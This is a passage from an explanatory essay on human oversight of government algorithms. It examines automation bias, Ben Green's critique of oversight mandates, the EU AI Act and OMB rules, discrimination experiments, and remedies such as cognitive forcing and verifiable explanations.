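A regulator would find such a duty hard to enforce. One wrong refusal can't show that an official was biased, and the regulator also needs to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a developer calls its software fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If an employer interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75% and the software fails that test. Interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer who saw nothing unfair in the result might be biased or might be right. Laux and Ruschemeier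 expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine training materials and time stamps. If an official signed a refusal eight seconds after opening the file, the log would be strong evidence that she had not read it.

A developer could also reduce automation bias by having its software present all its advice as uncertain, but officials would then reject more good advice. The Act does not address algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have preferred human mistakes to mistaken deference. That preference makes sense if it protects people's autonomy, but it does not help a claimant whom an official wrongly refuses against the software's advice.

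They also criticise the Act for sometimes letting developers declare their own systems not to be high-risk, for instance because a person properly reviews the output. If automation bias makes that review worthless, the exemption removes protection where it is most needed. Fraud-scoring systems probably don't qualify for the exemption, because the Act always treats software that profiles people in the listed areas as high-risk.

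Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match when a system identifies someone from biometric data such as faces. A second crew member made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment, but checking a photograph is a very different task, and the Act requires each person to verify the match separately.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, train and assess the staff who operate them, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply. The memorandum requires more evidence than Article 22 does, but it doesn't specify a test of how many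 AI mistakes the staff catch. It also doesn't bind counties and state courts, which run many of the American tools researchers have studied.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, who with Yiling Chen ran the earlier experiments on risk scores, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some forbid decisions made by software alone, some insist that officials remain free to override, and others ask for "meaningful" involvement supported by training or explanations. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that they share an untested assumption. His argument runs roughly as follows:

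1. An overseer is supposed to correct an algorithm's mistakes without rejecting its good advice.
2. Research shows that people can't do this reliably, even with discretion, training or explanations.
3. Requiring oversight therefore leaves a flawed algorithm's problems in place.
4. But the requirement makes the algorithm look safe, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected, and the overseer takes the blame for failures.
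5. Agencies should therefore have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review this case before the agency adopts the tool.

The second premise has a lot of support. Angelova and colleagues found that most of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But the judge in Dane County did better than the Public Safety Assessment would have done alone, and the Allegheny workers picked out many families whom a software fault had scored too low. These mixed results strongly support the claim that nobody can assume, without testing them, that a particular group of officials will succeed. Green's conclusion needs only that claim, not the stronger one that people can't oversee algorithms, which goes further than the evidence.

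Working conditions matter too. Green told the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted in Hindi 2025, *Green*). Evidence that oversight works in a well-staffed agency therefore wouldn't justify the same kind of oversight in an overloaded one.

The third premise is true of the algorithm but not necessarily of the decisions. Suppose software wrongly recommends refusing 60 honest claimants in every 1,000 requests, and an official catches 35% of these mistakes, the same share of wrong directives that the students caught in the flight simulator. She prevents 21 wrong refusals. Unless she also rejects many correct recommendations, the claimants are better off with her than with the software alone.

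Green's fourth premise is what turns a weak safeguard into a harmful one. Suppose that, without a reviewer, the agency would only have accepted software that wrongly refused 30 claimants in 1,000. Because an official will check the results, it buys the version that wrongly refuses 60. If she catches 35% of the mistakes, 39 honest claimants still lose their money, nine more than if the agency had never had a reviewer and had bought the better software. She would have to catch more than half of the mistakes to leave claimants better off. (All these figures are invented apart from the 35%.)

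There is good evidence that institutions use human oversight to defend algorithms. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose maker kept its exact workings secret. The court reasoned partly that the score would not determine the sentence, because judges could weigh it against other information. The DWP defends its fraud model in the same way. These cases don't show that Wisconsin or the DWP would have given up their tools without human oversight, so the size of the effect Green fears is unknown.

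The Wisconsin court also required written warnings about the score's limitations. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings in 2021 on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed people's risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. When the researchers added payment for accuracy, feedback and strong graphic warnings, people followed the advice less, but they mostly rejected it when it was closer to the truth. The participants weren't judges, who might take a legal warning more seriously. Still, the court required the warnings without evidence that they worked, and the best available test suggests that they don't.

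Meeting the burden of proof that Green proposes need not be expensive. An agency could mix five realistic files, each with a planted mistake, into the ordinary work of 20 officials. If the officials caught 80 of the 100 mistakes, their true detection rate would probably be between about 71% and 87%. The agency would also have to count how many correct recommendations the officials rejected. A stronger objection is that Green asks for proof before a change but not for the existing way of deciding, which may be worse. The Colorado trial answers this objection because it included cases decided without the score.

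### Dignity, explanation and appeal

Human review can serve purposes other than catching errors. *Better Together? Human Oversight as Means to Achieve Fairness in the European AI Act Governance* connects oversight with accountability, empathy and preventing discrimination. Where the GDPR allows automated decisions based on contract or consent, people have the right to human intervention, to express their view and to contest the decision. An official who phones a claimant, explains the refusal and listens to his response shows him a respect that software can't, even if she is no better at detecting fraud.

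This is a good reply to anyone who would judge reviewers only by their accuracy. But it doesn't defend most of the reviews described so far, in which the official signs off without speaking to the claimant, who gets no explanation or hearing. An agency could serve claimants better by letting software make the first decision and guaranteeing them a conversation with an official who has the time and power to change it. If agencies defend human involvement on these grounds, it should be judged separately, by whether claimants receive reasons they can answer and how often their answers change the result.

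Explaining decisions and allowing appeals can also improve accuracy, because claimants can supply facts missing from the software's data. But appeals help only the claimants who make them.

### Recruiters, bankers and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would prevent an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and decide how much borrowed money to pay back. They used the results to train two AIs, a *generic* one that used gender and nationality and a *fair* one that did not.

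Between June and August 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from the fair AI, and a third had advice from the generic AI. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade. Participants earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

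Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

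Yet this weak influence still changed who suffered discrimination. Participants who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men, as the AI did. The generic AI also shifted their choices towards Germans and away from Italians, while the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. An agency whose staff disagreed with its software nearly half the time could conclude that they were independent, even though the software was biasing their decisions against one group.

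A summary by EU Policy Lab (2025) says that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for reviewers whose main job isn't finding discrimination. Participants earned money for choosing productive applicants or reliable borrowers, but not for treating people equally. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. A reviewer whose only task is to find discrimination might do better.

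Gaudeul and colleagues also write that participants followed the generic AI more when its preferences matched their own. This could happen without selective adherence, because if preferences and advice influence a decision separately, people will agree with the AI more often when both favor the same choice. Personal preferences influenced choices by the same amount whether participants had either AI or no AI, so the experiment provides no evidence that the AI made it easier for people to act on their prejudices.

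### Training and changes to the order of work

The warning in this experiment failed, as warnings often do, but letting people experience an aid's failures seems to work better. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid make occasional wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. The researchers recorded which readings each person checked before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had experienced failures checked more of the relevant readings, but not all. Skitka's short lesson reduced commission errors, though she did not record whether people checked.

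Practice with one kind of software error may not prepare a reviewer for another. In a 2016 study by Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell, 45 people trained for three and a half hours and took a test a week later. Those who had trained with an aid that overlooked faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis in the test. If this holds for casework, showing the benefits official frauds that the software missed would not prepare her to recognise an honest claimant with a score of 84.

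An agency can also change when the official sees the score. In a 2022 study, Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer to finish. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, perhaps because they had already committed to their own findings.

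When most of the software's advice is good, officials who become more resistant to all of it can make more errors than they prevent. If the software is right in 940 of 1,000 cases, rejecting an additional 1% of its good advice loses about nine correct decisions. To make up for this, officials have to catch about nine more of its 60 mistakes, or 16%. Having officials decide before they see the advice is therefore most promising where the software is often wrong, or where wrongly following it does far more harm than wrongly rejecting it.

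Recording a view first is one example of a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three of these with 199 online participants who looked for low-carbohydrate substitutes in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it and others had to wait for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and staff in a busy office would have good reason to find a way around a step they disliked.

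### Outputs that officials can verify

Explanations are a popular remedy, and the GDPR and the AI Act both encourage them in some form, but they can easily backfire. In experiments on reviews and law school admission questions, Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The Joint Research Centre's participants could see exactly how gender affected each grade but still followed discriminatory advice.

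Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed in 2023 that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the answer. A route drawn through a maze does this, because anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. In several maze studies published the same year, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided.

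For the benefits official, "address: +30 points" explains the score but doesn't help her check it. "Five claims from this address", with a link to the council's list of hostels, could let her spot the mistake in seconds. In the earlier example, a check took five minutes and saved her only 2.9 minutes on average. If the link cut the check to two minutes, checking would save her more time than it took, even if her pay, character and manager stayed the same. At 99% reliability, the check would have to take less than half a minute to save her time overall.

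This works only for claims about facts that someone can look up. For example, a payslip can prove that the software has misread a claimant's income. An official can check the information behind a forecast, as Allegheny's workers could, but she can't check the forecast itself, because no document can prove whether a child would have entered foster care in the next two years.

### Remedies tried with officials

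Most of this evidence comes from students, online participants and medical staff. The table shows how much of it extends to public officials.

| Remedy | Effect in experiments | Tried with officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiencing failures in training | More checking, but still incomplete | Colorado trained social workers on cases where score and allegation conflicted, but did not test the training separately |
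| Deciding before seeing the advice | Less agreement with good and bad advice alike | Apparently not in a controlled trial |
| Other cognitive forcing | Less overreliance, but people dislike it | Apparently not |
| Explanations | Often more agreement, even with wrong answers | Yes, with Dutch police officers, whose trust did not change significantly |
| Easily verified outputs | Less overreliance when checking is much easier than the task | Not as an experiment, though Allegheny's workers could consult the correct records |
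| Planted errors | Fewer misses when targets are more common | Yes, at airports, but not with algorithmic advice |

Airport security is the best precedent for testing reviewers with planted errors. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells screeners whether they caught it. Airports do this because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues later found that newly trained American airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

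A reliable algorithm's mistakes are rare, like the targets baggage screeners look for, so planting extra mistakes should help officials notice the real ones. But a screener looks at every bag for himself, while a benefits official starts with a recommendation that someone else thinks is right. Reading a file also takes longer than looking at a bag, so each planted mistake would cost the agency more.

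Agencies could fill several of the gaps in the table without building anything new. Colorado's managers trained all roughly 170 workers in the trial before it began. If they had trained a random half first, the county could have compared how the two groups handled the same misleading scores.
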